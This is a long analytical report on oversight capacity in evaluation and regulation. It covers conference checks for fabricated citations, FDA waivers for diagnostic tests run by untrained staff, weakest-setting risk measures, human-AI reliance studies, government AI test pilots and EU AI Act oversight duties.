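Conferences have begun to add such checks. GPTZero scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and listed 50 with an invented reference. According to GPTZero, reviewers gave some of those papers an average rating of 8 out of 10.

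ICLR's organisers used software to compare the references in every submission with several databases and the web. Because the software raised many false alarms, the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people examined each flagged paper, and the organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference, subject to appeal.

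They do not say how many papers the check removed. They rejected 779 submissions, 4% of the total, for rule violations of all kinds. If GPTZero's finding of 50 in 300 were typical of all submissions, more than 3,000 would have contained an invented reference. Either the 300 were unusual, or many affected papers were among the 5,042 that authors withdrew, or the check missed most of them. An independent audit of the accepted papers could help show which explanation is right.

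ACL, a leading conference on language technology, provides better evidence of what software adds, because in 2026 it ran the check after peer review. Reviewers had already spotted many non-existent references, and those submissions had been rejected. ACL says the software then found more in over 100 accepted papers, and that senior organisers confirmed them by hand. The organisers withdrew the acceptances, although some authors may already have made travel plans, and the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

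Checking references earlier would spare authors and reviewers this trouble. EMNLP 2026 arranged for every reference in every submission to be checked, and for people to confirm any flags. If a paper has an unverifiable reference, its authors could lose the right to submit to that meeting and the next, according to GPTZero.

None of these conferences lets the software decide alone. The software replaces millions of look-ups with far fewer judgments, which people still have to make. ICLR and ACL have large committees for this. A small journal with one part-time editor could buy the same scan for a few cents but have nobody to sort the fabrications from the false alarms. Automatic checking could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak venues, which is now modest except at the extremes.

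ICLR is also trying to reduce the number of papers that need checking. About a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and the organisers rejected a quarter of those papers without full review. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one such paper. The rule frees reviewers' time but puts newcomers at some disadvantage, and the organisers acknowledge that many such papers were excellent.

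### What a reference check misses

A reference checker can confirm that a paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think such mismatches are more common than invented references, and reliable tools for finding them are still in development. The audits described here and the conferences' checks don't cover them. Courts have the same difficulty when lawyers cite real judgments for the wrong point.

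It is also becoming harder to check whether a cited work exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented title can acquire an entry once somebody cites it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their method accepts a title that several papers cite consistently, so it misses invented titles that have spread in this way. Ansari traced one of the invented NeurIPS references to an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. A language model may have learned the reference from that version.

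The audits count errors, but the harm from each one varies enormously. An invented reference for a fact that every specialist knows does little damage. Topaz's team found that 18 of the 30 references it checked in one cancer journal article on surgical techniques were fabricated. The University of Eastern Finland reports that some of them have since appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. The audits did not trace whether any patient was treated differently as a result.

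## Diagnostic tests approved for use by untrained staff

Before a clinic without a full laboratory can use a new blood test, US regulators generally require the manufacturer to show that staff with no laboratory training get reliable results with it. These staff are the users least likely to notice a mistake. The regulators do more of their checking in advance than AI conferences, which added automatic reference checks after invented references had already been published.

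The rule comes from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the federal law on testing human samples. Regulators class each test as waived, moderate complexity or high complexity. Laboratories that run moderate- or high-complexity tests must meet standards for staff qualifications and quality control. A doctor's office or pharmacy that runs only waived tests is exempt from nearly all of these standards. It has to enrol, pay a fee every two years and follow the manufacturer's instructions, according to *Certificate of Waiver Laboratory Project*, a page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees laboratories. Such sites make up 80% of the laboratories counted in CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023).

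### The two conditions

Tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears for home use, such as urine pregnancy tests, qualify for the waiver automatically. For most others, the manufacturer has to apply. The law requires the test to be simple and to have "an insignificant risk of an erroneous result". Under the law, qualifying tests include those so simple and accurate that user error is very unlikely, and those that pose no unreasonable risk of harm even if someone performs them incorrectly.

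FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) defines a "simple" test. The test should work on an untreated sample, such as urine or blood from a finger-prick, so one that requires spinning blood in a centrifuge is not simple. The operator should not have to do anything while the test runs, or calculate or interpret anything at the end. A 12-year-old should be able to read the instructions.

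FDA tries to make *e*, the error rate in the escape-rate formula, very low when these users run the tests, because it can't count on them to catch a wrong result.

### Finding out where a test breaks

The manufacturer starts with a risk analysis, a list of everything that could produce a wrong result. The FDA's examples include too little blood, steps in the wrong order, expired chemicals, a power failure and a colour-blind operator misreading a coloured line.

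The manufacturer then does flex studies, running the test under bad conditions to see when it fails. In one of FDA's examples, the instructions call for three drops of liquid. The manufacturer tries one to six drops and gets wrong results with fewer than two or more than five, so miscounting by one doesn't cause a wrong result. In another, a kit that should be refrigerated fails after freezing or after more than three days at 25°C.

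The manufacturer then needs a safeguard for each serious failure. A fail-safe mechanism prevents a wrong result from appearing, for example by locking the device if its chemicals have expired. A failure alert only warns the operator. A common one is a control sample with a known answer, which the operator tests from time to time to check that the kit still works. The manufacturer also has to show that the safeguard works under the conditions that made the test fail, for example that an alert appears when a kit has spent four days in a warm room.

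The FDA prefers fail-safe mechanisms wherever technically practicable and advises against relying on training alone. The evidence supports both positions. In Kenya, clinicians at Penda often left correct alerts unresolved, and in Pakistan, a 20-hour course did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice.

### Giving the test to untrained staff

FDA recommends a clinical study at three or more sites of the kind that will use the test, with one to three untrained operators at each site and at least nine in total. The operators should already work at the site, and FDA encourages manufacturers to pick the least-trained people likely to run the test. They get the same printed instructions as customers and no coaching, and they fit the testing around their normal duties. Where possible, an untrained operator and a trained operator each test every patient's sample, without seeing the other's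 result.

"Untrained" here means untrained in laboratory work. *Sensitivity and specificity of the Cobas Liat CT/NG/MG nucleic acid test*, a study of a test for sexually transmitted infections, classified operators by whether they reported any training or hands-on experience of laboratory testing as a trained professional. Its untrained operators were people such as nurses and medical assistants.

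FDA sets no overall number of samples. For tests with a yes-or-no result, FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020) suggests that each untrained operator run at least five positive and five negative samples, which makes 45 of each with nine operators. Even if the operators got all 45 positives right, the true rate of missed positives could be as high as 6%, so a study of the minimum size can't establish that errors are rare. The level of agreement FDA expects depends on how much harm a wrong result could do.

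### A test for bacterial infection

FebriDx measures two proteins in finger-prick blood to help clinicians judge whether a patient with a fever and a cough has a bacterial infection. The test is a plastic cassette with a built-in lancet and blood tube, and it shows the result as coloured lines. FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary* sets out the evidence for the waiver FebriDx received in March 2026.

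In the flex studies, the manufacturer's own trained staff tested weak positive samples, which should give a positive result about 95% of the time.

| Condition | Weak positives detected |
|---|---|
| Blood tube filled and emptied correctly | 15 of 15 |
| Test run at 42°C | 15 of 15 |
| Cassette dropped three feet without its pouch | 14 of 15 |
| 60-second delay before transferring the blood | 15 of 15 |
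| Blood tube only half full | 0 of 15 |
| Blood put directly on the test strip | 2 of 15 |
| Result read after 5 minutes | 10 of 15 |
| Result read after 10 minutes | 24 of 30 |

Heat, rough handling and short delays did little damage, but a half-filled tube made the test useless for these samples. The built-in control line shows only that the liquid in the cassette reached the strip, so users have to notice a half-filled tube themselves and follow the instructions for topping it up.

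The last row is also concerning because ten minutes is the minimum running time. The FDA attributed the misses to blood that had not yet cleared from the result window. It accepted an instruction to wait until the blood clears, which is another safeguard that depends on the user.

The trials with untrained users revealed a problem that heat and drop tests would have missed. In one study, users got the expected answer for one type of sample 79 times out of 90. Two people, who had probably misread the lines, accounted for most of the discrepancies. The manufacturer responded by simplifying the instructions, and six new users then read 90 mock results without a mistake, although reading mock results is easier than running the whole test.

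The main study took place at nine sites, with 16 untrained and 16 trained operators. The table compares their results.

| Untrained operator's result | Trained operator: bacterial | Trained operator: non-bacterial |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 106 | 8 |
| Non-bacterial | 1 | 480 |

The untrained operators matched 99.1% of the trained operators' bacterial results and 98.4% of their non-bacterial ones. These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, so if FebriDx gave both operators the same wrong result, it counted as a match. An earlier study had measured the test's accuracy with trained operators, so the new one only had to show that untrained operators did about as well. Some of the nine disagreements may have had nothing to do with training, because the two operators pricked the patient's finger separately and two trained operators might not always agree either.

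Extra bacterial results like these eight matter more where bacterial infections are rare. They made up 7% of the untrained operators' bacterial results in this study, which recruited additional patients likely to have a bacterial infection. If trained operators got a bacterial result for only 5% of patients and the agreement rates stayed the same, about 24% of the untrained operators' bacterial results would be extra. Some of the patients with extra results might get antibiotics they don't need.

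### Approval for one setting and not another

FebriDx was on the US market before the waiver, but only higher-complexity laboratories could use it, according to the trade magazine CLP. The test's distributor says the waiver opens up more than 300,000 further locations. FDA decides separately whether a test works and who may run it. A manufacturer can apply for both decisions at once, and FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application* lists clearance of the test with denial of the waiver as one possible outcome. Higher-complexity laboratories could then use the test, but clinics limited to waived tests could not.

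The waiver also covers only the approved type of sample and the approved instructions. A site that changes either is running a high-complexity test, for which it has no certificate. Even cutting test strips in half to make a kit last longer counts as a change.

FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Decision Summaries* lists more than 80 approvals since 2017, but the agency doesn't publish summaries of refusals, so it is hard to tell how often it refuses a waiver. For anyone designing a similar rule, a list of tests that worked in laboratories but failed with untrained staff would be at least as useful as the list of approvals.

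### What happens after approval

The study shows how well people do when they have the right instructions in front of them, but not whether they still have those instructions a year later. Government surveyors visited 4,214 waived sites between 2002 and 2004, and *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites* (Howerton, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) reported the results.

| Problem | Share of sites |
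|---|---|
| Staff who run the tests had changed within a year | 43% |
| Did not run the quality control the manufacturer specified | 21% |
| Did not have the current instructions | 12% |
| Used kits or materials past their expiry dates | 6% |
| Ran tests that were not waived | 5% |

Most sites followed the instructions, but at about a fifth, quality control was missing or incomplete. FDA relies on quality control as one of the failure alerts when it approves a test. The surveyors chose sites partly for convenience, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

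The surveyors did not measure how often the results were wrong, and good evidence on that is hard to find. Penney, Porter and colleagues (2016), in *Operator Influence on Blinded Diagnostic Accuracy of Point-of-Care Antigen Testing*, note that earlier reports found the operator had a significant effect on rapid tests for strep throat, one of the most common waived tests. A review of HIV programmes, *Performance of non-laboratory staff for diagnostic testing and specimen collection*, reports a 12% error rate when people without laboratory training used portable devices to count immune cells. None of the studies it covers gives a rate for laboratory staff using conventional equipment, so the review can't show how much of the 12% comes from lack of training.

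Waived sites get no routine inspections. For some years CMS visited about 2% of them annually to find problems and help fix them, but it stopped in 2016. Scott reports in *The Labs No One Inspects* that AACC, an association of laboratory professionals, wants the visits to resume and a new study of quality at these sites. One AACC member said in 2019 that the most recent studies were about 15 years old. Meanwhile, the number of waived sites had grown from 67,294 in 1993 to 186,746. According to CAP TODAY's *Pulling waived tests back*, when inspectors do find a problem, the law provides no strong enforcement measures unless patients are at risk or the site is running tests it shouldn't.

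Medtech Insight's *US FDA Agrees To CLIA Waiver Process Reforms* describes the opposite complaint, from a group with ties to the diagnostics industry that thought the standard FDA set for waivers in 2008 was too strict. Congress has since made FDA revise its guidance so that manufacturers can show accuracy by comparing untrained users with trained ones. A strict standard can leave clinicians without a rapid test. A throat culture takes 18 to 24 hours, as Penney and colleagues point out, so those clinicians have to decide on treatment before the result arrives. A rapid test that untrained staff sometimes get wrong may still be better than deciding without a result.

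Approval also can't protect patients from a fault that the manufacturer conceals. Magellan Diagnostics sold devices that gave inaccurate lead readings on blood drawn from the arm, and the Justice Department prosecuted the company for failing to tell FDA about the malfunction in time. One of the two models involved, LeadCare II, was used for more than half of all US blood lead tests between 2013 and 2017, though mostly on finger-prick samples. A small clinic that tests each child once would have little chance of discovering such a fault by itself.

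The waiver process is a well-designed test of whether untrained people can use a product, but there is very little checking afterward of whether they use it properly. Nobody knows how many wrong results get through, and the fact that the system has lasted a long time is only weak evidence that the number is small.

### Which parts would work for AI

The FDA wrote these rules for physical samples and test kits, so they apply to AI advice only by analogy. The operator study is the easiest part to copy. Researchers could recruit the least experienced clinicians at several ordinary clinics, give them an AI tool with only its normal instructions, and have experienced doctors use the same tool on the same patients. The difference between the two groups would show how much the tool's safety depends on the user. They would also need an independent measure of accuracy, because the groups would agree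 even if both accepted the same wrong advice.

A developer could also run flex studies, taking patient records for which the model gives good advice and damaging them one step at a time, by deleting the heart rate, misspelling a drug or mixing two languages. This would show how bad a record can get before the advice becomes dangerous, and whether the software warns the clinician at that point. Penda's experience suggests that these studies should include notes that clinicians write after the patient has gone to collect the medicines.

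A fail-safe mechanism could stop some AI errors. A court's filing system could refuse any order until every citation in it matches a real case, which would have stopped "Marriage of Twigg" even in a court with no clerks. The system would need an override for real cases missing from the database. This approach works only for errors that software can recognise, so it would not catch a well-written wrong diagnosis.

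General-purpose models would fail the FDA's first condition, because a user nearly always has to interpret what an LLM writes. To meet this condition, a developer would have to make the tool much narrower, limiting it to a short list of possible answers and making it refuse to answer anything else.

A tool with more uses also needs more tests. FebriDx has one use, which nine operators with ten samples each can cover in 90 tests. At the same rate, a tool that advises on 200 conditions would need 18,000 tests, not counting those for patients with two conditions at once. Testing only some of the conditions would reduce that number but could miss the ones where the model is dangerous.

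Models also change faster than this process allows. The main FebriDx study began in December 2024, and the waiver came 15 months later. A developer may replace a model several times in that period, and a newer version can be worse than some earlier ones at a particular task, as GPT-5.1 was at legal citations. FDA may require only flex studies and studies of how people use the device for a modified test whose quick-reference instructions stay almost the same. For a test kit, unchanged instructions suggest that the user's task has not changed much. An AI tool's answers can change completely while its screen and instructions stay the same, so a developer would at least have to repeat the accuracy tests. Keeping the approved version would avoid retesting but leave small clinics with an old model that makes more mistakes.

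Approving a product only for certain settings also requires some control over who uses it. Even with certificates and physical kits, 5% of the surveyed sites ran tests they were not allowed to run. Chatbots are much harder to restrict. The judge in Vijayawada tried an AI tool on her own initiative, and a rule that approved it only for courts with research staff could have stopped her only if she had known about it. The waiver is a better model for software that an institution buys and installs for one purpose, such as a sepsis score or a citation checker, because the vendor knows where it is in use and can withhold it from sites that don't qualify.

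## Should safety evaluations target the weakest setting?

The CLIA waiver depends on a form of weakest-setting evaluation, which judges a system by its results in the setting with the least oversight capacity. A system can fail in that setting even when its average results are acceptable.

### Average risk and worst-setting risk

Suppose three kinds of institution use the same diagnostic tool a million times a year, and a regulator limits the escape rate to 0.5%. (The figures are invented.)

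| Setting | Uses per year | Escape rate | Escaped errors | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospitals | 900,000 | 0.2% | 1,800 | Yes |
| Small hospitals | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | No |
| Remote clinics | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | No |
| All settings | 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 3,100 | Yes |

Average risk is the mean escape rate across settings, weighted by how often each setting uses the tool. Here it is 0.31%, so the tool passes, although its escape rate exceeds the limit in two of the three settings. Worst-setting risk is the highest escape rate in any setting, which here is 4%, eight times the limit.

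A regulator could also choose a measure between the two:

weighted risk = (1 − w) × average risk + w × worst-setting risk

The weight *w* is a policy choice, where 0 gives the average risk and 1 gives the risk in the worst setting. A small extra weight on remote clinics is enough to reject the tool. At 0.05, the weighted risk is 0.49% and the tool just passes, but at 0.06 it is 0.53% and the tool fails.

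This formula gives little weight to the small hospitals, which also exceed the limit. Averaging over the worst tenth of uses would include them. In the example, that tenth is the 100,000 uses in small hospitals and remote clinics, which together have an escape rate of 1.3%.

Machine learning has a well-known version of the worst-setting measure. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, so the model can do badly on a small group with little effect on its overall score. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced a method called group DRO, which instead minimises the error on the group where the model does worst. The mathematics behind it also gives a reason to use the measure. A model's error on any mix of groups is a weighted average of its errors on the individual groups, so the worst group's error is the highest that any mix can produce.

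A tool that meets the limit in its worst setting will therefore still meet it if use shifts between settings, as long as the rates within each setting stay the same. A tool that meets the limit only on average could exceed it after such a shift. In the example, the average would rise above 0.5% if remote clinics went from 10,000 uses a year to 65,000 and nothing else changed.

However, the average is a better guide to total harm than the weakest setting. Large hospitals have the lowest rate of escaped errors but account for 1,800 of the 3,100. A perfect solution for remote clinics would prevent only 400 of them.

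### What happens without the tool

Now suppose remote clinics make errors in 6% of cases without the tool, and the 4% covers all their errors with it, including the clinicians' own. A regulator who banned the tool there for exceeding the limit would raise errors from 400 to 600 a year, so patients in the setting with the worst result are better off with the tool.

The same comparison can also weigh against using the tool in a setting that passes. If doctors in large hospitals made errors in only 0.1% of cases without the tool, it would add 900 errors a year there while staying well within the limit. To decide whether an institution should use a tool, the regulator therefore needs both the escape rate and the error rate without the tool, measured in the same way.

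That second figure is often hard to get. Even the Penda trial, with more than 9,000 patients, couldn't rule out a small harm. Vendors also have an interest in choosing the worst baseline they can find. A regulator who accepts any improvement on poor care may leave remote clinics with a tool that nobody would tolerate in a city.

### The case for the weakest setting

A release usually reaches everyone, and the developer of a public chatbot can't tell how much people will check its answers. A large hospital can run its own trial and reject a model, but a remote clinic has to rely on whatever the developer tested.

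The clinic also has no later check, so an error that the developer misses will probably reach a patient there.

Monitoring after release can't make up for safety evaluations that leave out the weakest settings, because of surveillance bias: users with more capacity to check AI output find and report more of its errors. A developer that releases first and fixes problems as reports come in will mostly fix the problems of well-equipped users.

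Experiments on how people use AI advice give another reason to distrust averages. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses data on 1,621 people who saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss it with the AI. On average they did better than both the AI and people working alone, but they did worse than people working alone on every item the AI got wrong. Their gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. The tasks involved judging the sentiment of texts and solving logic problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine. Still, accuracy could fall in a setting where the AI is wrong unusually often, perhaps because patient records are incomplete, even while the average across settings improves.

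### Lost benefits

The most serious objection, which follows from the 6% example, is that holding a tool back because of its results in the weakest setting can take it away from the people with the worst alternatives. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the related criticism that safety benchmarks often treat a model's low score as proof that nobody should use it. A person and a model that make different mistakes can be more reliable together than either is alone.

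Evaluations can count the benefit of AI by measuring what the person and the model achieve together. It isn't safe to assume that the two complement each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

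In weak settings, the model will often know more than the clinician using it. The clinician would probably do better with the tool than without it, which supports offering it. But the developer shouldn't count on the clinician to catch the model's mistakes, so there is also a case for testing the tool as if nobody will correct it.

### Finding the weakest setting

The weakest setting can be hard to identify in advance. Epic's updated sepsis model did best at a hospital that serves many poor patients and worst at two large referral centres. An evaluator who had guessed from budgets alone would have tested it in the wrong place.

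If an evaluator measures every setting and picks the worst result, chance alone can make a setting appear to break the 0.5% limit. Suppose ten settings all have a true escape rate of 0.4%, and the evaluator checks 500 outputs in each. A setting appears to fail if the evaluator finds three or more errors, which happens in about a third of such samples. The probability that at least one of the ten appears to fail is 98%.

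Group DRO has similar weaknesses. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* warns that good results for the worst group in training may not carry over to new data, especially with very large models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the method can go wrong when one group's labels, the answers it treats as correct, are much less reliable than the other groups' labels. Clinical evaluations face the same risk. The physicians who rated Penda's visits often disagreed about whether a treatment was wrong, and a setting whose cases are hard to grade can look dangerous only because the graders are inconsistent.

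An evaluator can avoid much of this by choosing the setting by its oversight capacity before seeing any results. For example, the evaluator might specify a clinic with one clinician who has two years' experience, no laboratory on site and no specialist to phone. The operator studies for the CLIA waiver follow the same principle. The setting should be one where people will use the tool. Otherwise the evaluator may reject a useful product because it failed in a clinic that could never have run it.

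The setting chosen this way may not be the worst one. Some failures will be unrelated to capacity, as with the referral centres, so the evaluator also needs at least a few tests in other settings.

### Cost and better checking

To be 95% confident that an escape rate is below 0.5%, an evaluator has to check about 600 outputs and find no errors. Covering 40 combinations of language, type of clinic and level of staff would take 24,000 outputs, each judged by an expert. A small developer could not afford this, and a large one might use the expense as a reason to release the product in fewer places.

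However, an evaluator who can afford to test only one setting will learn the most from a weak one. In the example, 600 outputs from remote clinics would contain about 24 escaped errors, enough to show what tends to go wrong, while 600 from large hospitals would contain about one. A developer could test the weak setting first and the others only if the tool looked promising.

Spending some of that money on better checking might do more good. In the example, a new reviewer who caught half of the errors still getting through would stop 20 per 1,000 uses in a remote clinic and one per 1,000 uses in a large hospital. The large hospitals have more errors in total, but if a review takes equally long in both places, an hour of checking would stop 20 times as many errors in the clinics.

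Evaluation can support better checking, because a test in a weak setting can show how much checking is needed. To lower the rate of missed errors in remote clinics from 4% to 0.5%, a new check would have to catch seven out of eight errors that now escape. Small hospitals would need one that catches half. A regulator could approve the tool on the condition that each site adds the check it needs. But a clinic may never manage to hire a reviewer the developer is counting on, so the test should use the clinic's current staff.

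If a vendor can withhold a product from some sites, the regulator can compare errors with and without it in each setting and approve it only where it helps. A public chatbot can't be restricted this way. There is a good case for giving most of the weight in its evaluation to the users least able to check its answers, because a hospital's checks don't protect someone asking about chest pain at home.

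### Testing the model or the people using it

All of this assumes that evaluators measure what happens when real people use a system. Testing the system alone can give very different results. In a trial released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. Tested alone, the three LLMs in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

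Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested several conditions, they had trouble telling which was right. The models' medical knowledge was already good enough, so a higher score on a medical exam would not have fixed these problems. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

The result also shows a limit of the escape-rate formula, which treats people only as a filter for the model's errors. A filter cannot raise a 5% error rate, but these users were wrong at least 65% of the time because they missed correct answers that the model could have given them. Testing the model alone can therefore underestimate the risk in the weakest setting.

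*ChatBench* (2025) found smaller gaps when people answered standard benchmark questions with an AI's help. In some cases they did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Even in the most realistic test of the AI alone, in which it answered in its own words, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 10 percentage points. A large gap between two models could also shrink when people used them.

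The researchers then tried to predict how well people with AI would do on each question from the scores of people alone and the AI alone. The correlation was 0.55 when people first attempted the question themselves and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. These scores explain only about 30% to 40% of the variation between questions, so an evaluator who wants to know how well people will do with a system has to test people using it.

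### What developers and governments test

Developers usually publish test results with a new model in a document called a model card or system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 186 such release reports and 248 later sources, most from outside researchers, and checked them for seven topics, including bias, privacy and differences in performance between groups. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias. Outside researchers covered bias and differences in performance more thoroughly.

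All seven topics concern the model itself. The researchers left out effects that depend on how people use a system, partly because the developer of a general model often doesn't know where it will be used. We therefore can't tell from their figures how many system cards include tests with real users. But according to the figures, developers report little even about unequal performance, which they could measure without recruiting anyone.

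This matters most to institutions that can't run their own tests. Reuel and colleagues note that people choosing an AI system commonly rely on published results instead. In interviews, developers said they gave social-impact reporting low priority unless it helped sell the product or satisfied a rule. A remote clinic buys little and has no say over the rules, so it can't give developers either reason to report.

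The US government has tried testing the same application in several ways. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. Keeping a plot twist secret, for example, resembles keeping personal data private.

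Each application could go through three kinds of test. In model testing, it answered a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, ordinary users chatted with it for as long as they liked. The table shows example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst. They were published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency that ran the pilot.

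| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary users | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different task. Comparing different tests of the same application is more informative. The trip planner and the television guide had much lower risk scores with fixed prompts than with ordinary users, while the meal planner had a much higher one. Some of the fixed meal prompts combined a barbecue with coeliac disease or a nut allergy, which may be more demanding than most users' requests. Testing with fixed prompts can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk in ordinary use.

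In all three of NIST's examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three results. This is a worst-case measure, but it covers testing methods rather than places of use. Nobody in the pilot compared users who have expert help with users who don't.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for workplaces. Evaluators run the same scenarios with scripted tests and with real users, and score both in the same way. The software also records whether users ignored the AI, overruled it or went back to their old way of working. If an evaluator recruited one group of users from a teaching hospital and another from a village clinic, this design could directly measure the difference between the settings.

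An evaluation's results depend on whom the evaluator recruits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, finds that many of these studies use online crowd-workers and simulated AI systems. Crowd-workers may be a fair sample of the people who ask a chatbot about a rash, but they are a poor substitute for a nurse who has 30 patients waiting.

### Safety tests in ten languages

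Governments have already started to test one aspect of the weakest setting, language. In a pilot that Singapore AISI describes, a network of government institutes tested models' abilities in fourteen languages. Models learn from far more English than Telugu or Kiswahili, and Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can be less effective in languages with less training data.

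*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

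On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, by no more than about 10% to 15%. But against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so a safety result for one model is weak evidence about another.

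An evaluator could have guessed the weakest language wrong. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, which the researchers had not expected. English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other.

The exercise also compared human grades with those of a second LLM, which developers often use because human graders are slow and expensive. The LLM disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in English, Kiswahili, Malay and Cantonese. A common mistake by the LLM was to approve an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An evaluator who relied on the LLM's grades could easily rank the languages in the wrong order.

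These results are indicative at best. Most come from a single run, few people graded each language, and some prompts were awkward translations full of foreign names. The exercise was also narrower than a test of clinical safety, because it measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests and involved no real users. A model could refuse every such request in Kiswahili and still give a nurse the wrong dose. Nonsensical or invented answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, which is probably the more relevant warning for clinics.

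### Who is responsible for oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. It divides responsibility for that oversight between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, the institution that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

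The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it is dangerous.

Together these duties cover most of oversight capacity, since the provider must supply the tools and the deployer must supply the expertise and authority. Neither article mentions time, unless the word "support" includes it, so a reviewer with the right training and full authority but only forty seconds per case might satisfy the wording.

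| Part of oversight capacity | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Makes limits and output understandable | Assigns competent, trained people |
| Tools | Designs the interface and the means to stop the system | Provides support |
| Authority | Makes it possible to overrule the system | Gives overseers the authority to do so |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

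The division causes a problem for weak settings. A provider can reasonably design for a trained overseer, because the law requires the deployer to supply one. A small clinic has the same obligation but may have only one nurse. If the provider's instructions call for a specialist and the clinic assigns the nurse, the clinic is probably in breach. That does not make its patients any safer, and the provider may never have tested the system with anyone like the nurse.

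Another part of the Act comes closer to requiring such a test. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer and the likely context of use, and to test the system against thresholds they set in advance. But it doesn't specify whether those thresholds apply to the average or the worst setting, and testing in real-world conditions is optional. In the example of the three kinds of institution, a provider could set a threshold of 0.5% for average use and pass.

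The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control where this is disproportionate under the law. The Act has no similar requirement for systems that help judges research the law.

Enforcing these duties will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still hard to define. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see that an institution appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could overrule the system in practice. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point is sound. Gaube and colleagues suggest judging oversight by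 how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a more useful standard. An inspector could use planted errors to apply it.

Inspectors will have to wait to enforce any of this. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in courts and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. The reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards providers need were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

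The same regulation relaxed the Act's general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises. That burden is real, but a small firm that finds training too expensive is also likely to have few other people who could notice a mistake.

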